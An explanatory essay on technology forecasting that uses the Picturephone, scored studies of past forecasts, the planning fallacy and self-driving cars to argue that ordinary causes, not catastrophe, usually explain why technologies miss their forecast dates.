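# Why technologies arrive later than forecast, and whether delay needs a catastrophe to explain it

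## What does it mean for a technology to be late?

Technological forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, by what year, and sometimes how many people will use it. Companies do it to justify investment, and governments do it to plan. The technology often doesn't arrive by the forecast year, and people usually attribute the delay to difficult engineering or slow adoption. Some people, mostly in debates about artificial intelligence, argue that certain technologies are so close and so badly wanted that only a disaster on the scale of a world war could delay them for long.

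A technology is late when it arrives after the date given in a stated forecast, so one that nobody predicted cannot be late, however long it took. Lateness also depends on which event counts as arrival, and people often have different events in mind without realizing it.

### Invention, product, diffusion

Invention is showing that a thing can be done. A product is something people can buy and rely on. Diffusion is the spread of that product through the economy until using it is ordinary. In *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, Godin (2013) dates economists' first sequences of this kind to the late 1940s and early 1950s, and finds an earlier sketch in anthropologists' debates about how cultures change. He likens the scheme to the linear model of innovation, in which each step follows the last in a fixed order.

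Development doesn't always follow this scheme in order. A product that disappoints its buyers goes back to the laboratory, and some inventions spread a little before they are reliable. But the scheme works well enough for making a forecast specific, which matters because an inventor may say a technology has arrived years before a shopper would agree and decades before a statistician would.

### The Picturephone

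The idea of a telephone with a picture is nearly as old as the telephone. The British magazine Punch ran a cartoon of one in 1878, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, a short history of the device. In 1927 the American telephone company AT&T added moving pictures to a call between Washington and New York, though only the people in New York could see a picture. Germany's post office opened public video booths in Berlin and Leipzig in 1936.

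AT&T's own product took longer. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had a prototype of the Picturephone by the late 1950s and exhibited it at the New York World's Fair in 1964. That July, Scientific American's *First Picturephone Requires an Enormous Pocket* (1964) repeated the company's description of it as the first dialable visual telephone with an acceptable picture, so AT&T considered the invention finished. Booths opened the same year in New York, Chicago and Washington, but they charged $16 to $27 for three minutes and attracted few customers. A version for offices and homes followed in Pittsburgh. Young (2020), in *CMU Celebrates Picturephone's 50th Anniversary by Recreating Historic First Call*, dates the start of commercial service to a call on 30 June 1970 between the city's mayor and John Harper of the aluminium company Alcoa.

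AT&T's videophone had a black-and-white screen about five inches square, and both parties to a call needed one. It required three pairs of wires where an ordinary telephone needed one, with an amplifier every mile, and the picture used about 300 times as much bandwidth as the sound. AT&T nonetheless predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch, there were 33 sets in Pittsburgh. The company conceded that homes probably wouldn't widely adopt the service until the 1990s, and in 1973 it stopped trying to sell it nationwide. *Our love affair with the videophone* estimates that research and development cost $500 million between 1966 and 1973 alone.

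Video calls did become common, but much later and on other machines. By the summer of 2010, 19% of American adults had ever tried one, and 4% of internet users took part in one on any given day, up from 2% in April 2009, according to Pew Research Center's *Video Calling and Video Chat* (2010). In Britain, 35% of online adults made video calls at least weekly in the year to February 2020, and 71% did by May, during the coronavirus pandemic, according to *Online Nation* (2020) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

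The American and British surveys asked different questions, so their results don't form a single trend. Video calling became common in Britain in 2020, if "common" means that most people with an internet connection do it every week. A forecast of "video telephones by 1970" would have given the right year for the Pittsburgh launch but been fifty years too early for common use.

Pessimistic forecasts were no more accurate. Some time after 2000, Invention & Technology called the Picturephone the technology of the future that "always has been, always will be", arguing that most people do not want to see or be seen by the person they are talking to.

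The reason AT&T missed by so much is still disputed. According to NYU's *The PicturePhone*, the failure surprised the company because Bell Labs' achievements had until then always led to successful products. A. Michael Noll, who had drawn up business plans and done market research at AT&T, concluded in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) that neither the technology nor its cost had much to do with the result. He argued that a picture added little to a telephone call and may have made it worse for some users. Kraut and Fish replied in *Prospects for video telephony* (1995) that Noll overstated the case. They pointed out that compression, costs, standards and data transport were all improving, and that people in recent field trials had kept using their video phones. Steve Schnaars and Cliff Wymbs, in a 2004 paper summarised in *Our love affair with the videophone*, agreed with Noll that the device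 met no consumer need, but also blamed its cost, a depressed economy and the lack of a critical mass, since nobody wanted to buy a device that nobody else had.

Later events support Kraut and Fish about the long run, since a great many people wanted video calls once the calls were cheap and cameras were everywhere. That does not quite refute Noll, who was writing about the service AT&T actually offered. The jump in 2020 also came when people could not easily meet in person, which made seeing each other on a call more valuable.

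### Amara's law

Amara's law is the maxim that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who for many years headed the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation.

The origin of Amara's Law is unclear. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the wording to 1978. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, found no clear occasion for it but relays a suggestion from colleagues that Amara was saying it from some time in the 1960s or 1970s. Farnam Street's *Gates' Law* calls him only the most probable source. A similar saying was in circulation by 1965, when the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider wrote in *Libraries of the Future* that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten, which he quoted as "a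 modern maxim". Bill Gates printed a version with two years and ten in 1996, according to the quotation site WIST (2023).

The differences between the variants show that the maxim is not a law in the sense a physicist or an economist would use the word. The variants disagree about how long the short run is, and they describe different things: Licklider's is about what people can do, Gates's about what will happen, and Amara's about the effects of a technology. None gives the size of the error or rests on a set of forecasts that anyone could check. When "short" and "long" are left undefined, almost any history can be made to fit, because a technology that has disappointed so far may still be in its short run. Technologies that failed permanently do not fit, but people who repeat the maxim seldom mention them. Measuring the bias would require collecting dated forecasts and scoring them.

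Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a column for the engineering magazine IEEE Micro, offers an explanation for the short-run half of the law, which says that people overestimate a technology's early effects. It argues that designers work on well-defined problems with people who share their goals, while their customers are mostly organisations whose departments have separate budgets and priorities. Even a clearly superior device must get through procurement, compatibility checks, training and resistance from people with settled routines. Forecasters overlook these obstacles and predict too early a date, and the column describes the result as "not failure, just a delay due to friction".

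Digital music is the column's main example. MP3 compression made music files small enough to send over a network, which solved the engineering problem. The file-sharing service Napster then showed that people wanted music in this form, but there were no licences to cover it and no workable way to pay. The business settled down only after the arrival of a newer audio format with a more predictable licensing scheme, then Apple's iPod and iTunes store, and eventually subscription streaming. The same history also explains the long-run half of the maxim. Once people overcome the frictions, many firms experiment at once, each building on what the others have learned, and the changes add up to something no single forecaster knew enough to foresee.

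This account is plausible, and the music case fits it closely. But the column relies on examples, and the main ones are technologies that eventually succeeded, so every delay will look like a mere delay. Not all of them are cases of friction, either. According to the column, OpenAI's language models did not work right away in 2019 or 2020 and needed repeated revision, which sounds at least partly like a technology that was not yet good enough.

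### What can make a technology late

Friction is only one of several explanations for delay. *Technical shortfall* is delay because the technology cannot yet do the job reliably or cheaply enough. The Picturephone's small, coarse picture and its price are both examples. *Friction* is the ordinary difficulty of adopting a technology that does work: retraining, reorganisation, old equipment, contracts, law and habit. The trouble over music licences was friction. A related problem is the lack of a *complement*, something else that must exist before a technology is worth adopting, as cars need roads. The first office in Pittsburgh to install a Picturephone had this problem because there was hardly anyone to call.

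*Restraint* is delay that occurs because people or governments chose to slow, limit or forgo a technology. A government that bans a technology is exercising restraint, and so is a company that holds back a working product because it fears the consequences. A customer who decides against buying a Picturephone is not exercising restraint in this sense.

*Catastrophe* means an event, such as a major war, a pandemic or a collapse, large enough to stop or reverse technical work across much of the world. The definition is deliberately strict, because if every slump and scandal counted, it would be trivially true that only catastrophes hold technologies back. It excludes single accidents and recessions, including the depressed economy that Schnaars and Wymbs mention. The Second World War is a more serious candidate, and it led Germany to close its public videophone system in 1940 and use the cables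 for telegraph messages and television. The pandemic of 2020 was a disaster, but technical work continued through it in most places, and it sped up the spread of video calls.

A technology may also be late only because the forecast was bad. Suppose a firm promises to build a machine in three years when any competent team would need ten. In the fourth year the machine is late by the firm's forecast, but there are no lost years to explain. Noll reads the Picturephone this way. If few people in the 1970s had any use for the service, then the forecast of a million subscribers was wrong from the start, and no obstacle is needed to explain why AT&T never reached it.

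The line between a bad forecast and a real delay is not sharp. A forecast that leaves out friction is a bad one, and friction will also slow the technology, a combination the IEEE Micro column describes. A rough test is whether a well-informed person at the time, with nothing to sell, would have named the same date. If so, something probably held the technology up afterwards, and it makes sense to look for the cause. If not, what needs explaining is why anyone believed the date.

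### Past dates and future dates

Two questions about delay are easily confused, though they call for different evidence. The first is why a technology missed a date that has already passed. For this question, anyone can check whether a disaster occurred. AT&T's targets for the Picturephone were 1975, 1980 and the mid-1980s. No war or plague stopped telephone engineering across much of the world in those years, so catastrophe can't explain the Picturephone's delay, whether or not one agrees with Noll.

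The other question is what would explain a technology missing a date that is still in the future. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects some machine by 2040 and asks what the most likely explanation would be if it hadn't arrived by then. There is no record to consult, so the answer depends on how likely the forecaster thinks the ordinary causes of delay are. A forecaster who thinks the engineering is almost finished, the buyers are eager and a ban is out of the question has already ruled out most of these causes, so catastrophe is almost the only explanation left, even if it was never likely. One who gives decent odds to an ordinary delay, or to having misjudged the date, will expect one of those instead. Some forecasters exclude disaster from the start by saying "by 2040, barring a catastrophe". This is a *conditional forecast*, one that applies only if a stated condition is met, so a catastrophe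 would leave it untested.

Past peacetime delays cannot prove that the next delay will have a peaceful cause, because the next technology may be different and a bad enough disaster would leave nobody to record it. But they are a reason not to rule out ordinary causes too quickly. In 1970 AT&T had working hardware, a telephone network to run it on and a research laboratory whose inventions had always sold, yet its forecast for 1975 was wrong by a factor of hundreds.

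## Are technologies usually later than forecast?

AT&T's forecast for the Picturephone was badly wrong, but one well-known failure doesn't show how forecasts usually turn out. A fairer test is to take a whole set of old forecasts and score every one. Studies that have done this found success rates from 14% to 76% for forecasts made more than ten years ahead. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as a success.

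### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities to rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that the innovation hadn't happened yet but still might, and a 5 meant that the forecast made the rater wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as right if its average rating was 2 or lower.

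The judges passed about 45% of the forecasts overall and about 80% of those in computers and communication, but no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields. Cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, and satellite broadcasts straight to people's homes were among the forecasts they rated highest. They put the use of nuclear explosives for mining near the bottom, along with both forecasts of human hibernation (one for hours or days, the other for months or years).

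Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. They described a separate list of 25 less likely possibilities as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, calculates that these odds range from about 17% to 83%, so everything on the main list should have had a better than 83% chance. On that reading, they were hugely overconfident. He concedes that the book is ambiguous about how far Kahn and Wiener were making predictions, since they also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

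In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) thinks the error was natural. He argues that a writer in 1966 who projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. He also points out that the automated grocery store was feasible by 1998 but unwanted, so not every disappointment was an engineering failure.

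Albright counts a forecast as wrong only if the technology arrives late or never. If a forecaster says that something will exist by 2000 and it appears in 1975, the forecast counts as right. His result therefore shows that more than half of these innovations missed their deadline, but not how many of the rest came sooner than Kahn and Wiener would have guessed.

### Weapons for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher score. Kott and Perconti, both then at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 statements made between 1991 and 2000 about ground warfare technology in 2020. The statements came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an army planning project and an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists marked them from 0 to 1, giving partial marks to forecasts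 that were partly right. A statement earned full marks if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests, someone was selling one, or a military was using one, even experimentally.

The average mark was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technologies scored higher than those about physical ones. Statements about sensing, command, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The estimated probability of a difference this large arising by chance is 0.4% or 3.5%, depending on whether a mark of exactly half counts as a success.

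The scoring rule is generous to the forecasters. Kott and Perconti scored whether a working product existed somewhere, not how widely armies had adopted it, reasoning that adoption depends on whether a war breaks out. They also left out statements too vague to score. They were harder on the forecasters in one respect, because they rewrote cautious statements ("if research goes well, this may be available") as flat assertions. A few statements said that something would *not* exist by 2020, such as laser weapons on ground or air platforms, but most could be wrong only if a technology failed to appear in time.

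Albright explains the better record in computing by noting that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Forecasters of hibernation had no such trend to extend. Kott and Perconti find the same pattern in their own data, but consider the reasons far from obvious.

### Forecasts that name a year

A stricter method counts a forecast as wrong if the event happens much earlier than predicted, as well as much later. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) took forecasts that named a year and allowed each a margin of error of 30% of the forecast's length. A 1990 forecast of a technology arriving in 2000 therefore succeeded if it arrived between 1997 and 2003. If the technology arrived in 1993, the forecast failed, whereas Kott and Perconti would have given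 it full marks.

By this rule, about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14% of those for eleven years or more. Predicting the year a technology will arrive is much harder than predicting that it will arrive by a deadline, so these low rates are no reason to doubt Kott and Perconti's figure. Fye and colleagues also found that statistical methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

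Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time required as to underestimate it, which counts against the view that technologies usually run late. Mullins, one of the co-authors, later got the same result from a larger set. Her *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) took 769 forecasts, all at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They covered population, energy, the economy and other subjects as well as technology. She and her team were able to check 435 of them. Of the 128 about technology, 47 (37%) succeeded under the same 30% rule. Longer forecasts did no worse than shorter ones, which suggests that the steep decline Fye and colleagues saw after ten years does not apply to forecasting in general.

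Success rates varied more between documents than between forecast horizons. Trend-based forecasts in a NASA study of space succeeded 68% of the time, while forecasts in a 1964 survey of experts by RAND, an American research organisation, succeeded 16% of the time. Mullins calculates that random guessing would have succeeded about 21% of the time and concludes that every method did better. Her statistical test cannot support that conclusion, because it could only detect a method doing worse than chance, and the expert forecasts came out slightly below 21%.

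A larger problem with the even split between early and late is that it covers only events that had happened, because nobody can measure how late a technology is until it arrives. Mullins therefore calculated timing errors for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis. She had already excluded twelve others whose dates were off by more than 23 years.

Suppose a forecaster predicts ten inventions for 2000. Three come five years early, three come five years late, and four have still not appeared. The average timing error is zero because it leaves out the four missing inventions, yet seven of the ten missed their date by being late. The 187 forecasts with no recorded timing error in Mullins's data could hide a similar imbalance. They can't all be counted as late technologies, since many concerned things like population or economic growth, and the researchers did not look for a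 later date when a forecast said that an existing state of affairs would continue. But the finding that forecasts err equally in both directions holds only for events that eventually occurred.

### Extending a trend

In these studies, the forecasters chose what to predict and when to expect it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, removed that choice. They tested how accurate forecasts of a technology's cost would have been if someone had simply assumed that its recent trend would continue. This method is called hindcasting. The researcher makes a forecast for a date in the past, using only the data available before then, and compares it with what happened.

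They started with yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and a great many industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs were falling clearly enough to rule out chance. For each technology and each possible starting year, the method works as follows:

1. Take the logarithm of the cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line.
2. Average the last five annual changes in the logarithm. This average is the trend.
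3. Extend the line from the current cost for as many years as the forecast covers.
4. Compare the result with the cost that followed. If the real cost was higher than the forecast, progress was slower than the trend implied.

Suppose the cost of a device has fallen from $100 to $61 in five years, or about 10% a year. Continuing the trend for another ten years gives a forecast of about $22. If the device then costs $30, progress has been slower than forecast, and if it costs $15, progress has been faster.

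Repeating this for every starting year and every horizon up to 20 years produced 6,391 forecasts. Some technologies have much more erratic costs than others, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the recent volatility of the technology's cost, and could then pool the errors from transistors and beer. They also worked out how the errors ought to grow if costs follow a random walk with a trend, meaning that each year's cost moves by the trend plus a random shock and the shocks never wash out. The average squared error should then be proportional to

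τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of annual changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks piling up. The second comes from having estimated the trend from only a few years of data, since a slightly wrong slope leads further astray the longer one follows it. With m = 5, the typical error at ten years is five times the typical error at one year.

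The real errors grew at about this rate. They were consistently larger than the simplest version of the model predicts, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by another like it. Farmer and Lafond detected no bias towards optimism or pessimism in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though fewer of the technologies had records long enough to test.

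Forecasts that extend a cost trend for a decade are therefore often wrong, but not consistently in one direction. This is good evidence about cost trends but poor evidence about the dates that enthusiasts name, because every technology in the sample was already being made and had several years of price data. Enthusiasts usually name dates for things that nobody can buy yet. Their dates may also be affected by the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which does not affect a formula.

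A study restricted to technologies that improved will also miss disappointments like nuclear electricity. Farmer and Lafond dropped it and 12 other technologies for lack of clear improvement. The cost of nuclear electricity generally rose, and for several decades experts' forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

A cost forecast also can't tell us when anyone will find a use for the technology, or what else engineers will invent. Projecting the price of a transistor ten years ahead is a much smaller step than deducing from it what the world will be like. The software engineer Dan Luu graded the predictions of several well-known futurists. He gives Ray Kurzweil an accuracy of 7%, and lists the assumption that exponential progress must continue among Kurzweil's methods.

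### Forecasts that were too slow

Solar panels, which Farmer and Lafond used in their test, are the best-known case of forecasters expecting too little progress. Solar capacity cost $256 a watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and 82 cents in 2013. Between 1980 and 2013, the price fell by about 10% a year. Rupert Way and colleagues showed in 2022 that energy researchers' planning models had projected slower falls than those that followed, even though the modellers had a product already on sale and a long record of its price.

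Forecasting from 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030. They considered a continued price fall of roughly 10% a year most likely. Their forecast covers only the panels. The rest of a solar installation had not been getting cheaper as quickly, so someone who forecast panel prices correctly could still predict cheap solar electricity too early.

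Other technologies have also done better than expected. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that forecasts are far too optimistic, but names wireless telephony and computers as exceptions that surprised even some of their inventors. In *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007) reviewed five decades of forecasts about American factories and found the same mixture. Technologies for integrating factory systems disappointed in the 1980s, while in the 1990s the internet spread much faster than forecast.

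In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected dozens of predicted dates for human-level artificial intelligence. Many fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whenever it was made, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. More recent AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Forecasts of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, are easier to check because they come due within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters, found that progress on the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 was faster than its median expert had predicted. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, graded its own scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*, and judged that events were running behind the scenario's schedule.

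These two findings don't conflict, because one group's forecast was cautious and the other's was bold. The groups also forecast different things. A benchmark score measures what a system can do on a test, while a scenario also includes what people then do with the system, so more of it can happen later than forecast.

### Which forecasts get checked

Muehlhauser (2019) complains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most arguments for or against long-range forecasting rest on examples, either of forecasts that look prescient or of ones that failed badly. Both make better stories than a forecast that was wrong by two years. A bold forecast whose date passes without result is especially easy to remember, and this alone could make technologies seem later than they are.

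Muehlhauser was looking for something better on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and he commissioned the study by Mullins. He came away thinking that we can learn very little from the historical record. Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet might have made this true in one decade if "wide access" means thousands of users, and in a later decade if it means millions or billions. Whether the forecast was early, on time or late depends on which number the forecasters had in mind, and nobody can ask them.

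Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody kept the right figures. Mullins could check only 57% of the forecasts she had judged clear enough to assess, and there is no way to tell whether the other 43% were more or less accurate.

A success rate also means little without some idea of how hard the forecasts were. Anyone can score well with easy forecasts, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. In one study of mental health care that Kott and Perconti cite, 13 of 18 forecasts held up after 30 years, but half of the 18 were forecasts that something would not happen. Muehlhauser would like to compare old forecasts with a simple rule or a poll from the same date, but he rarely can, and he doesn't find the random-guess baselines used by Fye and Mullins convincing. Few forecasters said how confident they were, and few had much reason to be careful,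 since hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts.

Studies of past forecasts make forecasters look too optimistic when they leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti counted predicted technologies that failed to appear, but not unpredicted ones that did appear. They regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their work and of the field. A list of technologies expected by 2000 will always contain some that never arrived, but it won't contain the unexpected ones that would offset those failures.

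The record therefore does not support the general claim that technologies usually arrive later than forecast. When forecasters extend a measured trend for about a decade, they err in both directions. When they name a year for an event that eventually happens, early and late errors are about equally common. The stronger evidence of lateness comes from lists of inventions expected by a deadline. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's hundred inventions had not arrived by 2000, and nearly a fifth of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements scored less than half marks even under a generous rule. No world war or general collapse stopped technical work between 1967 and 2000, or between 1991 and 2018, when the Army scientists scored the statements. Even in ordinary times, technologies miss deadlines by years, or altogether, often enough that no disaster is needed to explain it.

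## Why do forecasters miss the work between a demonstration and a product?

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they have often been late before. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*.

They argue that planners take an "internal approach", thinking about the parts of the job in front of them and neglecting how long similar jobs have taken. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Any one of these is unlikely to go wrong, but the chance that at least one does can be high, and people are bad at judging that chance intuitively. Adding time for slippage rarely helps enough, because people start from the original date and don't move far from it.

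Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured this error in 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate of the day they would hand in the thesis. On average they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the real error was larger. Only 30% finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by the date they had given for the case in which everything went as badly as it could. The estimates were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did.

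In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their past experience with the prediction they were making. When students predicted how long someone else would take, they overestimated the time. This may help explain why the scored forecasts of outside experts err in both directions, while companies' own launch dates have a reputation for being too early.

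Large projects do no better than a thesis with one author. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer at Oxford, has compiled a database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that nearly 48% of big projects finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% also deliver the promised benefits. More than four in five of the projects that stay on budget are therefore late.

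*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) breaks down cost overruns by project type for a smaller set. Dams cost 96% more than planned on average, railways 40% and roads 24%. Engineers have long built all three, so most of these overruns have little to do with unproven technology. New technology can make things worse. In 1969 the mayor of Montreal promised that the stadium for the 1976 Olympics would be the first with a retractable roof, but the builders didn't have the roof in place until 1989.

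### The outside view

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to ask how long similar projects usually take. Forecasters now call this taking the outside view. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes how a city might use it to plan a subway. The planners collect comparable finished projects, compare each one's estimated cost with its final cost, and raise their own estimate accordingly, by more if they will accept less risk of an overrun. They don't have to foresee what will go wrong, because the final costs of past projects already include the effects of floods, lawsuits and bankrupt suppliers.

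NASA did something similar by judgement in the 1960s. Its cost engineers estimated $10 billion for the Apollo moon programme, and its leaders told them they were wrong to assume that everything would work. The engineers raised their estimate to $13 billion, and the leaders asked Congress for $20 billion. Flyvbjerg considers this the main reason that Apollo stayed within its budget. Apollo also met President Kennedy's deadline of landing on the moon before 1970, so a difficult technology can arrive on time if its budget allows for likely setbacks.

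The weakness of the outside view is that the forecaster has to choose a comparison class. Kahneman and Tversky point out that one could predict a novel's sales from the author's other books, books on the same subject or hardback novels in general. A broad class provides more data than a narrow one, but the cases may not be much alike. A poorly chosen class can mislead the forecaster. Hong Kong's railway company planned the territory's first high-speed line from its own experience of urban and conventional rail, which is easier to build, and the line ran late and over budget.

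New technology is the hardest case because nothing quite like it exists. Someone in 2015 who wanted to know when driverless taxis would be common could have compared them with smartphone apps, which spread in a few years, or with new safety equipment in cars, which takes decades. The forecast would have depended largely on which comparison they chose. Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing projects by the percentage they went over budget instead of by absolute cost, since a reactor and a piece of software may have little in common except that their planners were too hopeful. A forecaster could do the same with schedules, but this method corrects a plan, so it is useful only once a plan exists. It also can't allow for a delay longer than any on record, and *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* acknowledges that it may miss such extremes.

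### Who gains from an early date

Some forecasters knowingly give dates that are too early because they benefit from them. A company that admits its product needs fifteen years will struggle to raise money from a venture fund that has to repay its own investors in ten. Once the fund has invested, it also benefits from an early date, because it hopes to sell its stake at a higher price. The founder gets the money well before facing any consequences for missing the date.

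Flyvbjerg calls the deliberate version strategic misrepresentation. He quotes a transport consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". In 2003 Flyvbjerg argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had blamed optimism for what was often deceit. He and Kahneman later agreed that both contribute, and that deceit matters more when a lot of money is at stake. Outsiders can't easily tell them apart because both produce the same early date. Money can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kahneman and Tversky report that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

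Competition for funds can make forecast dates too early even if everyone is honest and unbiased. Suppose three teams propose to build the same machine, and each would need ten years. They estimate seven, ten and thirteen. The funder picks the team that said seven, and the machine arrives three years late although the average estimate was right. Flyvbjerg calls this "survival of the unfittest", in which the projects that look best on paper tend to have the largest errors.

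### Six steps in a row

Kahneman and Tversky's point about the building can be put in numbers. Suppose a product needs six steps, each of which must finish before the next begins, and each has an 80% chance of being on time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six are on time is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

A planner who looks at any one step sees that it will probably finish on time, but the whole sequence runs to schedule only about a quarter of the time. One late step delays the product unless the plan includes enough spare time or another step finishes early enough to make up for it.

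Real steps are seldom independent, because a team that does well at one is likely to do well at the others. Suppose half of all teams are strong, with a 95% chance of finishing each step on time, and half are weak, with a 65% chance. The average for any one step is still 80%. But the strong teams finish all six on time 74% of the time and the weak ones 8%, so the overall chance is about 41%. A team that has finished five steps on time is probably a strong one, so its chance of finishing the sixth on time is about 91%.

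The correct calculation therefore multiplies the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example of the mistake. The statistician Nate Silver listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which implies a chance of under 2% for all six. After Trump had managed four, the same method gave him a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%. A long list of steps can make almost anything look improbable, so the same caution applies to an AGI estimate that multiplies ten of them.

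Parallel routes to the same product make it more likely to arrive on time. If three independent teams each have a 26% chance of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.74³, or about 60%. The gain is smaller when the routes share an obstacle. If all three teams depend on the same regulator for their sixth step, and the regulator has an 80% chance of being ready, the chance falls to about 56%, and adding more teams could never raise it above 80%.

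This arithmetic shows why a demonstration can mislead, since someone who has seen the first step succeed may not have counted the others. It doesn't show that any particular forecast is wrong.

### Self-driving cars

Impressive demonstrations of self-driving cars came early. In 1995, a computer steered a Carnegie Mellon University minivan for about 98% of a trip across the United States, while the researchers on board worked the pedals. Ten years later, five vehicles with nobody inside completed a 132-mile desert course in a competition run by the US Defense Department's research agency. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009.

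The forecasts grew bolder after that. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In August 2016, Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in a commercial ride service in 2021. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020.

Brin's forecast came closest. In 2017 Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, began giving rides to selected families around Phoenix, but with an employee at the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. Ford gave up on its plan in 2022, when Argo AI, the company developing the system, closed. Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

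The main difficulty was rare situations. Ordinary traffic makes up nearly all driving, and engineers can see their cars fail at it every day. But a situation that comes up once in a million miles takes, on average, a million miles of driving to encounter. As engineers fix the common failures, the remaining ones are rarer and take more driving to find. Simulation helps, but mainly with situations that somebody has thought to include.

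Two incidents in San Francisco show what such situations are like. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and there were so many requests at once that cars sat blocking the streets.

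Proving that a car is safe has the same cost structure as finding its faults. If fatal crashes occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than r, a tester needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%, which works out at

n ≈ 3/r

American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. To show that the cars are ten times safer, the fleet would have to drive ten times as far. A major software change also weakens the evidence from earlier miles. Crashes that injure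 people are much more common than deaths, so a company can measure those sooner.

Engineering effort may grow more slowly than the mileage. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving team from 2017 to 2022, counts reliability in nines (90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on) and says that each extra nine takes about the same amount of work. Even so, a car that handles 90% of its journeys needs four more nines to reach 99.999%. If each takes two years, the product is still eight years away when the demonstration looks nearly perfect.

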